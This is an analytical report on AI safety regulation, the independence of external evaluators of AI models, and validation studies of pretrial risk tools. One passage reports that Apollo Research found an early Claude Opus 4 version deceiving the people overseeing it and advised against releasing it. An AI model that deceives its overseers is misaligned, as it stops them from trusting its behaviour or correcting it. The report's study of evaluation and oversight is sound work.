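The federal government has probably not yet overridden state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But overriding a state law would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, not just an executive order.

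The White House has asked for an act that would override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes the proposal, which was not law in July 2026. A discussion draft of a federal AI bill from the US House of Representatives (2026) is dated June 2. Congress does not appear to have passed either by early December, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on schedule.

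### Federal promises

The federal government has meanwhile set up a voluntary review. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. Officials finished the framework by August 1, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether the text would be published. On September 9, a coalition was still urging the president to release it, in a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot know what the reviewers test or what happens if a model does badly.

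The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is public and only two pages long. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
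- An internal team checks that the controls are operating as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

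It also had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

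It is also unclear who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai has a stake in the answer as the head of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. "Auditor or evaluator" could mean an accounting firm that checks paperwork or a laboratory that tests models. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), interprets the pledge to include the second kind. The company has given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR will publish its results. This choice does not bind the other five signatories.

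### The rules side by side

These are the binding laws.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those with "systemic risk" models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Close to California's |
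| Trigger | Putting a model on the EU market | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | Close to California's |
| Repeat | Continuous, with no fixed interval | Summaries on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Close to California's |
| Who may evaluate | The developer or an outsider; the Commission can also step in | The developer; outsiders optional | The developer; outsiders optional |
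| Access for outsiders | Guaranteed only to the Commission and its experts | None guaranteed | None guaranteed |
| Published | No duty to publish results | Framework, summary of results, role of any outside evaluators | Close to California's |
| After a bad result | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can restrict or recall the model | Whatever the developer's framework requires | Whatever the developer's framework requires |
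| After a breach | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The next table covers the voluntary commitments.

| | EU code, safety chapter | White House accord | Federal pre-release review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Signatories with "systemic risk" models | Six companies | Those that opt in |
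| Trigger | Release, and set points during development | None; controls run during training and deployment | Planned release |
| Repeat | When risks change, and every six months for the most capable models | No interval | Unclear |
| Who may evaluate | The developer and, with two exemptions, independent evaluators | The developer, plus an external auditor or evaluator | The federal government |
| Access for outsiders | "Adequate" | Unclear | Up to a month before release |
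| Published | A summary, if needed | Unclear | Unclear; framework itself unpublished as of September 9 |
| After a bad result | Safeguards, delay or withdrawal if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | The company fixes the problem, under board oversight | Unclear |
| After a breach | No separate penalty, but the company must show another way of meeting Article 55 | No legal penalty | Unclear |

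### One model under each rule

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has annual revenue of $600 million. In mid-2027 it trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and tests whether the model can help make biological weapons. Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards for a score above 40 percent, and the model scores 45 percent.

Larkfield must reduce the risk before selling the model in the EU. If it has signed the code, it must also send the AI Office a report and, unless an exemption applies, bring in an outside evaluator. In California and New York, it must add the safeguards its framework requires and publish a summary of the result. The White House accord has no effect on Larkfield because the company never signed it.

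If Larkfield had set its threshold at 60 percent, the same score of 45 would not have triggered extra safeguards under its framework. Neither state could have objected, but the Commission could have, because Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks regardless of their own policies.

If Larkfield's revenue had been $400 million, California would have required only the basic report, with no risk assessment. If Larkfield had trained the model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only the EU's rules would have applied.

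### Does anyone have to check the tests?

Suppose Larkfield's test consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, and models that do well on it are no more useful to someone building a weapon than models that do badly. Then the 45 percent and the threshold of 40 would both mean very little.

Neither state law requires anyone to find this out. SB 53 bars developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but Larkfield would be honestly reporting a real test result. Larkfield must also describe how it assesses its thresholds. An expert could see from the description that the test is weak and complain publicly, but Larkfield would have no duty to respond. New York's regulator might one day require more.

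Whether a test satisfies Article 55 depends on whether it reflects the "state of the art". That standard would rule out Larkfield's quiz if better tests were available. But the standard is relative, so if every available biology test were poor, the best of them would still qualify. A court could likewise consider a pretrial tool with an AUC of 0.55 state of the art if no other tool did better. SB 36 would at least require the county to measure and publish that AUC.

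Of these texts, only the EU code sets an explicit standard for the quality of a test. It requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have "internal validity" and "external validity". Internal validity means that the result is right on the test's own terms. If Larkfield's model had seen the answers during training, the 45 percent result would not be internally valid. External validity, which the quiz would lack, means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

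A signatory therefore has to consider whether its tests measure what they are supposed to. But it can argue for external validity from a test's design, for instance by showing that the questions resemble problems that weapon makers face. It does not have to show that models with higher scores gave people more real help. The outside evaluators required by the code must assess the model but need not audit the company's tests, although a difference between their results and the company's would be a warning sign. The remaining check is the AI Office, which receives the report and can question the company's reasoning.

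The federal review could expose a poor test in the same way if government testers ran a better one, but their test would also produce only a score.

The White House accord is harder to classify. Its external auditor is to assess whether the internal controls, which include monitoring a model's capabilities, are working. On a narrow reading, the auditor would check that Larkfield ran its biology test on schedule and sent the result to the right people. On a broad reading, a control that cannot detect a dangerous ability is not working, so the auditor would have to examine the test itself, and the accord would go further than any of the binding laws. The six companies will largely settle which reading applies when they decide whom to hire by December 31 and what to ask the auditors to examine.

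## Who did the auditing, and how independent were they?

The six companies that signed the White House accord will each choose their own external auditor. That doesn't make the audits worthless, because an auditor can be independent in some ways and not in others. There are five questions to ask:

- Who selects the auditor? Someone who wants a good result can pick an auditor who tends to give good results.
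- Who pays for the work?
- Who controls the data? An auditor can't find a problem in records that nobody hands over.
- Who may block publication?
- Whom does the auditor depend on for future work? A consultancy that is free to publish a harsh report may still want the next contract.

### Three auditors in California

California's Judicial Council ran the state's pilot program and also validated the tools that the pilot courts used. According to the council's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2023), a study of the PSA in Sonoma County, one of the four goals legislators set for the program was to "expand the use and validation" of pretrial risk tools. That goal gave the council some reason to judge the tools favorably.

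In other ways the council was well placed. The state funded it, so it did not have to win contracts from the counties it was checking. The pilot courts had to give it data, and it used arrest records from the state's Department of Justice, so it did not rely on the county alone to learn who had been rearrested. It reported weak results along with strong ones. Sonoma's AUCs were 0.73 for missed hearings and for new arrests, but only 0.60 for new violent arrests.

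Yolo County's probation department had much more control over its auditor. In October 2023 it hired RDA Consulting to validate the tool the department uses. It paid for the study and supplied all three data files. It will also need another study by 2027, which RDA may hope to carry out.

The department also chose the nine officers RDA surveyed about how they use the tool, and it had input on the questions. Officers chosen by their managers might hesitate to admit to skipping interviews or ignoring the scoring guide. This has little effect on the accuracy figures, which come from records. But the department could not lawfully have withheld a bad result, because SB 36 requires agencies to publish their validation studies.

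San Francisco's auditor had a different kind of tie. Skog and Lacoe work at the California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute that receives general funding from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that developed the PSA. The lab has also taken the foundation's money for other pretrial research. For the San Francisco study, the lab did not seek the foundation's support and worked without its input, "to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest". It disclosed all of this on the study's first page. The lab presumably still hopes the general funding will continue, but readers know about the funding and can take it into account.

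Skog and Lacoe found that some of the PSA's scales were not calibrated by race or sex in San Francisco County. Christopher Lowenkamp had earlier tested the PSA on the county's cases from 2010 to 2013 and found that all three scales predicted adequately, but he did not test whether accuracy varied by race or gender. According to Stanford Law School, Lowenkamp created the PSA with Marie VanNostrand.

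The law explains the difference between the outsider's findings and those of the tool's creator at least as well as the outsider's independence does. SB 36 required the later study to test for bias, and no such law existed when Lowenkamp's study came out in 2016.

### Studies that the PSA's developer supported

Arnold Ventures has supported several validations of its own tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Fulton* (2023), DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues at RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, tested the PSA on past cases from Fulton County, Georgia, to help officials decide whether to adopt it. They found that the tool predicted outcomes and found no evidence of bias by race or sex.

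In their acknowledgments, they thank Arnold Ventures for its support, and Kristin Bechtel and Virginia Bersch for their "insights, feedback, and direction". Bechtel had reviewed a fact sheet on the PSA for Arnold Ventures in 2019. Arnold Ventures' staff profile, *Virginia Bersch*, describes Bersch as helping to manage the tool's nationwide rollout. "Direction" may have meant only keeping the project on schedule, but it is hard to call a study independent of the developer when the researchers took direction from someone helping to roll out the tool.

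RTI International's *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Pierce* (2023) and *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Thurston* (2023), which cover two counties in Washington State, thank the same two people. A grant from the foundation also paid for RTI's Kentucky study, which DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) published in an academic journal. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that trains courts to use the PSA, says in *Why It Matters* that RTI will study the tool's performance and whether local versions would work better.

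None of this means RTI's numbers are wrong, and the Fulton study includes at least one useful safeguard. County officials wrote the list of charges that counted as violent, which could have affected the results, so DeMichele and colleagues repeated the analysis with Arnold Ventures' own list. They got similar results.

The developer's influence may matter more after a study is finished. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's web page *PSA Research* summarizes studies of the tool. Its entry for Pierce County gives AUCs of 0.61 for new arrests and 0.66 for new violent arrests. For missed hearings, it describes the AUC only as "a bit lower" and above 0.50. A court official comparing counties would most want the exact figure for missed hearings, since it is the worst of the three. The page also leaves out the San Francisco study.

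Yet the page does report that one of the PSA's scales had only weak evidence of validity in McLean County, Illinois. It also describes a 2021 study of Lucas County, Ohio, by Lowenkamp, DeMichele and a third researcher. The three could not replicate an earlier published study of the county, and they found that the scale for missed hearings was poorly calibrated by race and gender. So one of the PSA's creators and an RTI researcher published findings that the developer would not have wanted, and the developer's project publicized them.

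### The consultants who checked PATTERN

The reviewers of PATTERN, the federal prison tool, had unusually good access, but the agency that hired them had also commissioned the tool. In April 2019 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired a team to develop PATTERN, and in August 2020 it hired two other researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review it.

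Hester and Labrecque received the developers' data and code. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), they found wrong point values in three places in the published scoring tables and a wrong cutoff between risk levels. More seriously, the code counted each day that a prisoner worked in the federal prison industries as a separate completed program, and it credited people for joining other programs instead of checking whether they finished. Nobody could have found these mistakes from the tool's AUC, which was high.

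The consultants then worked with research staff at the Bureau of Prisons, the agency that uses PATTERN. At first the two groups calculated prisoners' scores separately and compared the results to catch each other's errors. Then they corrected the tool together. A later report from the National Institute of Justice presents the corrected version and the consultants' validation of it, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. The consultants were therefore testing a tool they had helped correct. The AUCs are still evidence, because they are based on real arrests, but a reviewer who hadn't worked on the corrections would have been more likely to notice any mistakes in them.

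The First Step Act also required an "Independent Review Committee". The National Institute of Justice said that the Act's deadlines left no time for its usual competitive process, and it chose the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as the committee's host. The Act required the host to have expertise in risk assessment, and a statement posted by the Justice Roundtable objected that Hudson seemed to have "little or no expertise" in it.

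### Do independent auditors reach different results?

*Pretrial Assessments* (2024), from the national association of pretrial agencies (NAPSA), covers 17 validation studies. Four of them, from three places, report racial bias or disparities. The table below groups the studies by who conducted them.

| Auditor | Places | Racial bias or disparity, according to NAPSA |
|---|---|---|
| RTI International | Fulton, Pierce and Thurston Counties; Kentucky (2020 and 2023) | None in four studies; the 2023 Kentucky study did not test for it |
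| A team that included one of the tool's creators | Federal PTRA; Virginia | None |
| University researchers | Bernalillo County, Colorado, El Paso, Houston, San Francisco, Volusia County | San Francisco |
| Maxarth, a private consultancy | Allegheny County; Washington, D.C. | Allegheny County, for missed hearings only |
| State courts or a state committee | Minnesota (2021 and 2023) | Both studies |

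At first sight, a study's independence seems to matter a great deal to whether it finds racial bias. Sixteen of the studies tested for it. Six of those were done either by RTI with the developer's funding or by a team that included one of the tool's creators. None of the six found bias, while four of the other ten did.

There are too few studies to support that conclusion. If ties to a developer made no difference and the four unfavorable results fell at random among the 16 studies, all four would still land among the ten without such ties about 12 percent of the time. The figure rises to 18 percent if the two Minnesota studies, which examined the same tool, are counted as one.

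The pattern also depends on two doubtful classifications. San Francisco counts as untied only because the developer did not pay for that particular study. NAPSA records "No" for Kentucky in 2020, although, according to its own summary, the researchers found some differences by race in how well the tool predicted missed hearings. They concluded that these differences did not lead to disparate impacts. If San Francisco counts as tied and Kentucky as a "Yes", the two groups barely differ, with two of seven tied studies and three of nine untied ones finding a racial difference.

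Minnesota provides the strongest evidence against assuming that insiders hide problems. Its Judicial Branch examined a tool that its own courts used and reported that the tool overestimated risk for some racial groups and underestimated it for others.

Larger reviews of related tools provide better evidence. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) collected results on 30,165 people from 83 studies of nine tools that predict violence or other offending. It compared studies that the tools' designers had coauthored with studies by independent researchers. The diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of predictive accuracy, was 6.2 in the designers' studies and 3.1 in the independent ones.

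For example, a tool that flags 75 percent of the people who go on to offend would also wrongly flag a third of those who do not if its ratio were 6, and half of them if it were 3.

None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed that connection as a conflict of interest, even though some of the journals that published them required authors to disclose potential conflicts.

This evidence also calls for caution, because only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. Singh and colleagues also found no clear effect when they grouped people at moderate risk with those at low risk rather than high risk. Designers may also get better results because they train their staff well and use the tool as intended. That explanation would be weaker for the PSA, because software scores it from court records.

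Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether designers reported stronger results, and the reviewers had a stake in the answer. One review found that designers did. The three designers of two of the tools then reanalyzed the evidence on those tools and found no such effect. A master's thesis supervised by other designers also found none. Singh and colleagues criticize both the reanalysis and the thesis for not using proper statistical tests.

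Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, that studies typically overestimated a tool's performance when they were small or when the tool's developers were among the authors. For the sentencing tool in the Ohio Risk Assessment System, the family that includes Yolo's tool, they found no eligible study by anyone but its developers.

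But independence does not guarantee a sound study. In the same review, Fazel and colleagues looked closely at 16 independent studies with more than 500 people each and judged that 14 had a high risk of bias because of weaknesses in their methods.

These reviews make it reasonable to expect somewhat more favorable results when a tool's developers study it themselves. They provide much less evidence about studies that a developer only pays for, like RTI's, because they grouped studies by author, not by funder.

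### Were most validations not independent?

One advocacy group claims that independent or third-party researchers did not carry out most of the validation studies it found. Its information on validation covered 33 places and came mostly from interviews.

By contrast, third parties produced most of the 17 studies on NAPSA's list, if "third party" means someone outside the court system. They were universities, consultancies and RTI. But the list is not a fair sample. It includes only studies that looked for bias or disparities, which are probably better than average, and NAPSA's members run the programs that use these tools. NAPSA also thanks Brian Brittain, who co-wrote the Volusia County study on the list, for contributing to its paper.

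The claim seems stronger under a stricter standard. Many of the 17 studies fail if we exclude those the developer paid for and those where the agency that uses the tool selected and paid the auditor. Probably none pass if a study also can't depend on the agencies that hold the records, because even an outside group needs permission to see the files. The researchers who validated the PSA for Multnomah County, Oregon, in January 2026 first had to sign data access agreements with local agencies.

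The advocacy group is therefore probably right if by "independent" it means independent in all five ways, but it has not shown that its claim holds in the ordinary sense of the word. A court also can't use the group's figure to decide which validations to distrust, because it would need the answers to the five questions for each study.

### External evaluators of AI models

The same questions apply to outside organizations that test AI models. The biggest difference is who controls the thing being tested. A county can let researchers copy its records, but an AI developer usually keeps its model on its own computers and decides who may use it, which version they may use and for how long.

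The nonprofit METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has taken free access to models and computing credits. It is more financially independent than RDA or RTI. But METR noted in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before publication. METR said that its other published reports had not required this approval, and that this one did because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

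OpenAI told METR things about the model's training that an outsider would not normally learn, which made the evaluation more informative. In return, METR gave OpenAI a veto over the report. Readers can't know whether the approval process removed anything, but they at least know that it took place.

The terms of Anthropic's 2026 arrangement with METR look better, since they provide for both access and publication, but METR will still need Anthropic's permission to examine the next model. An evaluator that takes no fee can therefore depend on a company as much as a paid consultant does, because it cannot do its work without access.

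Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published that advice in its May 2025 system card for the model and said that it had since largely fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but the public learned of Apollo's advice because the company chose to publish it.

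In November 2025, OpenAI described its general terms for outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It also reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. The payment rule removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an assessor who wants to work on the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

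Government institutes avoid some of these pressures. Taxpayers fund both Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither needs a developer's money. But both institutes have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release under voluntary agreements, which means the companies still control access.

CAISI didn't need an agreement to evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, because anyone can download them. Of the evaluations described here, the developer had the least control over this one. But CAISI had interests of its own. The Commerce Department, which runs it, has also told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. A finding that a Chinese rival is unsafe suits that mission, much as a finding that pretrial tools work suited the Judicial Council's instruction to expand their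 use.

| | Who selects | Who pays | Who controls the data or model | Who can block publication | Whom the auditor needs in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial Council, pilot counties | Legislators | The state | Local agencies, with a legal duty to share | Nobody, under SB 36 | Legislators |
| RDA Consulting, Yolo County | The probation department | The probation department | The probation department | Nobody, under SB 36 | The probation department and others like it |
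| RTI, Fulton County | The developer's project | Arnold Ventures | The county | Unclear | Arnold Ventures |
| PATTERN consultants | The Justice Department | The Justice Department | The Bureau of Prisons | Nobody, under the First Step Act | The Justice Department |
| METR, GPT-5 | OpenAI and METR | METR | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, for access |
| CAISI, DeepSeek | The US government | The US government | Nobody, since anyone can download the models | The US government | The US government |

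The pretrial auditors were generally more independent than the dangerous-capability evaluators when it came to publication. Yolo's probation department had more influence over RDA in most respects than OpenAI had over METR, but a law required the department to publish the result.

### The case for testing in-house

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They can test a model during training, but outsiders often see it only when it is nearly finished. OpenAI acted on its own early results when it paused some internal work on Astra in August 2026. Developers also know which tools and settings bring out a model's best performance, and they can run biological tests without sending dangerous material, or a version of the model without safeguards, to another organization.

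The pretrial record supports part of this argument. Hester and Labrecque found PATTERN's coding errors because they had the kind of access insiders have. Minnesota's courts found bias in their own tool. Many of the studies by independent researchers that Fazel and colleagues reviewed were weak, so an outsider with little time or skill may add only formal approval.

But auditors can have access and expertise and still be independent. PATTERN's consultants got the data and code without joining the Bureau of Prisons, and METR's team at Anthropic has access like an employee's. In-house testing also does worst on the five questions, because the answer to each is the company. In-house testers need their employer's approval to publish and to keep their jobs.

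### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, and one of the disagreements concerns METR. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

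The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts do not establish who is right. A company can have a legitimate complaint about how an employee shares information, even with an evaluator it invited. OpenAI's models are valuable, and some details of how they work could help an attacker. A company could also apply a confidentiality policy more strictly when the information is embarrassing.

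The dispute matters for external evaluation because evaluators can run their own tests but rely on employees to explain how the developer trained the model, which results looked odd and what the company decided not to measure. If employees believe that a frank conversation with METR could cost them their jobs, they will say less, and METR may not know what it has missed. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, unless employees can tell in advance which conversations the policy allows.

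## What data did the auditors have, and what could they not see?

A fully independent auditor can still get the wrong answer from incomplete records. Validation studies of pretrial tools, even when everyone cooperates, have no data on what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them.

### Selective labels

A study can learn only from released people, since a person in jail cannot skip a hearing or be arrested on the street. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty. The "label" is the recorded outcome, and it is selective because judges' release decisions, which the tool is supposed to improve, determine who has one.

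Suppose police in an invented county arrest 300 people, and the county's tool sorts them into three equal groups.

| Score | People | Would fail if released |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10 |
| Medium | 100 | 30 |
| High | 100 | 60 |

If judges released everyone, 100 people would fail and 200 would not, which makes 20,000 pairs of one person who fails and one who does not. The person who fails would have the higher score in 12,300 pairs, and the two scores would tie in 5,400. Counting each tie as half, the AUC would be 0.75, which counts as strong.

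Now suppose the judges jail everyone with a high score. A researcher sees outcomes only for the low and medium groups, which have the same numbers as County A did earlier, and calculates an AUC of 0.66. The tool now looks only moderately predictive, though it hasn't changed. The failure rates for low and medium scores are still correct, so officials could safely use them in a release matrix.

Jailing the riskiest people can also make a tool look better than it is. In another invented county, the score is worthless. Of the 100 people with low scores and the 100 with high scores, 40 in each group would fail if released. The judges ignore the score. They jail 30 of the low scorers because relatives have warned the court, correctly, that these people plan to leave the state.

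| Score | Released | Failed | Failure rate in the study | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 10 | 14% | 40% |
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

The AUC among the released people is 0.65, although the true figure is 0.5. The tool appears predictive in the study only because of what the judges knew. If officials believed the study and told judges to release everyone with a low score, 40 percent of those people would fail instead of the expected 14 percent.

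Real judges are less perceptive than that, and both effects can occur in the same county. The AUC alone does not show which is larger.

*Smart decarceration*, by DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, offers some evidence on whom courts jail. It uses records of 28,188 people whom a large southeastern county jailed in 2017 and 2018, with PSA new-arrest scores calculated afterward. Of these, 8,199 stayed in jail until their cases ended. The county had clearly not detained people by score, since 37 percent of the detained had a score of 1 or 2, and more people with a 5 or 6 went free (1,399) than stayed in jail (1,229).

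Money was probably part of the reason. The court ordered that only 15 percent of people be held for the whole period, but 29 percent were. Most of those held without such an order had presumably been offered bail and couldn't pay it. A validation study in such a county would leave out many of its poorest defendants.

### Statistical remedies

Researchers have several ways to deal with the missing outcomes, and each replaces them with an assumption.

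The most direct way to handle missing outcomes is imputation, which means filling them in with predictions. DeMichele and colleagues trained a model on 18 facts about each person, such as age, charge and criminal history, to predict which detained people would have been arrested again if released. The model predicted that 24 percent would have been, close to the 22 percent rearrested among those who were released. They then estimated that if the county had released everyone with a score of 3 or less and nobody else, it would have released 565 more people and had 13 percent fewer new arrests.

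This works only if the records capture whatever led judges to detain people, or something closely related to it. DeMichele and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be wrong if judges were reacting to something like a defendant's tattoos or the absence of family in court. They cite the similarity between predicted and actual arrest rates at each score as support for the method. This is weak support, because a model trained only on released people will predict that detained people with similar records would behave like them. They also got consistent results from four other methods, but those methods share the same assumption.

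*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, explains why the assumption may fail. If judges also act on unrecorded facts, then jailed and released people with identical records are not random samples of the same population.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used a method called contraction to avoid guessing at the missing outcomes. It requires courts where cases go to judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others.

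Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail. A researcher takes the 90 people the lenient judge released and, on paper, jails the 10 with the highest risk scores. If 6 of those 10 failed, the remaining 80 include 12 failures. Selecting by score therefore leaves as many people free as the strict judge did, with three fewer failures. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, because the researcher removes people from the released group and never has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

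Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using predicted risk to decide whom to jail could cut pretrial failures by about a fifth or more without jailing more people. Their method, contraction, compares judges who differ in leniency, so it cannot be used in a small county with one judge. It also cannot show what people jailed by even the most lenient judge would have done if released.

A related approach treats judge assignment as a lottery. Some defendants go free only because they drew a lenient judge, so their outcomes are evidence about similar people who drew a strict one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea using instrumental variables, a standard tool for estimating cause and effect from chance differences. The usual assumption is that the judge affects the outcome only by releasing or jailing the person. If lenient judges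 also order fewer check-ins, and check-ins help people come to court, the estimate will be biased.

Researchers can also give extra weight to released people who resemble the detained. This method assumes that every type of defendant has some chance of release, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is unreasonable when experts choose whom to release by predicting the outcome under study. If judges never release people charged with murder, there is nobody to give extra weight to. Researchers can instead assume that anyone whom all judges would jail would have failed if released, but a study that assumes the judges are right can't test whether a tool would correct them.

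The most cautious option is to calculate a range. Suppose 100 people have a score of 4. Judges release 70, and 14 of them fail, a rate of 20 percent. The true rate for the whole group is 14 percent if none of the 30 detained people would have failed, and 44 percent if all of them would have. That range is too wide to be of much use to anyone writing a matrix, so researchers narrow it with an explicit assumption. If the detained are at least as likely to fail as the released, and at most twice as likely, the range is 20 to 26 percent. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds of this kind, and *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) shows how to test how much a conclusion depends on such assumptions.

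Any county that knows how many people it detained at each score can calculate a simple range like this one, even if it has only one judge. The arithmetic takes minutes, and a reader who doubts the assumption can redo it with a different one.

Researchers can at least disclose the problem. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to predict reoffending, and states that its sample excludes people who were in jail. It calls correcting for this "imperative" before anyone uses such an evaluation to guide real decisions.

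### New Mexico's missing jail logs

All of these remedies assume that researchers know who was released and when. In New Mexico they often didn't.

The state's court administration had researchers at the University of New Mexico check the PSA across the state. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, December 2025) reports the results. The researchers received 53,268 cases from six judicial districts and could use 10,872 of them, about one in five.

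| District | Cases received | Average new-arrest score | Flagged for violence | Cases used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh | 15,985 | 3.11 | 21% | 0 |
| Third | 12,763 | 3.29 | 20% | 0 |
| Thirteenth | 11,937 | 2.85 | 13% | 8,253 |
| First | 6,206 | 3.19 | 16% | 2,619 |
| Sixth | 5,115 | 3.56 | 24% | 0 |
| Fourth | 1,262 | 3.52 | 20% | 0 |

(In a few places the study calls its second usable district the Eleventh or the Twelfth. The courts it lists there are in Sandoval and Valencia Counties, which belong to the Thirteenth.)

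The main obstacle was jail release logs, which were missing for at least 40.5 percent of cases overall and for 50 to 60 percent in some counties. Many of the remaining logs were handwritten or badly scanned, and software could not read them. Santa Fe County had nearly complete logs, but hundreds of its cases had wrong dates or incomplete entries. Without a release date, a researcher can't tell whether someone who was never arrested again had stayed out of trouble or had been in jail the whole time.

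Dropping four districts removed 35,125 cases. Another 7,271 cases from the two remaining districts were excluded because, for example, the person stayed in jail throughout, was free for less than three days, or had incomplete outcome data.

The cases left in the final sample were unrepresentative. The Thirteenth District, which had the lowest average on all three PSA measures, supplied 76 percent of them, while the Sixth District, which had the highest new-arrest scores and the most violence flags, supplied none. Even the two usable districts differed considerably, with 79 percent of defendants coming to court in the Thirteenth and 65 percent in the First. There is little reason to assume the other four would match either one.

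Severson and colleagues describe released defendants as the population for whom risk assessment is "most relevant to judicial decision-making". That is questionable, because judges have to decide about every defendant, including those they detain. The study also makes no correction for selective labels.

The sample may also have included people who were not released. A table in the study lists 83.4 percent as released before trial. If the other 1,800 or so were in jail and the researchers counted them as successes, the success rates are too high.

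The study was missing race for 64.6 percent of its sample and would not have satisfied SB 36. Among the people whose race was known, 78 were Black and 275 were American Indian, too few to test for bias at each of the six score levels.

The researchers checked the state's outcome records against their own searches of court and jail records. The two agreed in 99 percent of cases on missed hearings, 92.7 percent on new arrests or charges, and 95.7 percent on violent ones. Only 6 percent of the sample had a new violent arrest or charge, though, so disagreements over violent ones, at 4.3 percent of cases, were nearly as common as the outcome the flag is supposed to predict.

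The AUCs were 0.71 for missed hearings, 0.68 for new arrests or charges and 0.58 for violent ones. Severson and colleagues recommended that New Mexico keep using the PSA, fix its records and repeat the study regularly.

The evidence supports that advice for missed hearings and new arrests in the two districts. For the other four, it is closer to carrying on without evidence. There is a case for doing so, because dropping the tool would also have been a decision without evidence, and judges would still have had to estimate risk somehow. But the study could not have detected racial bias, so the recommendation to continue is not evidence that there was none.

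### San Francisco's two safety rates

San Francisco had plenty of data in 2026, but its officials disagreed about what to count.

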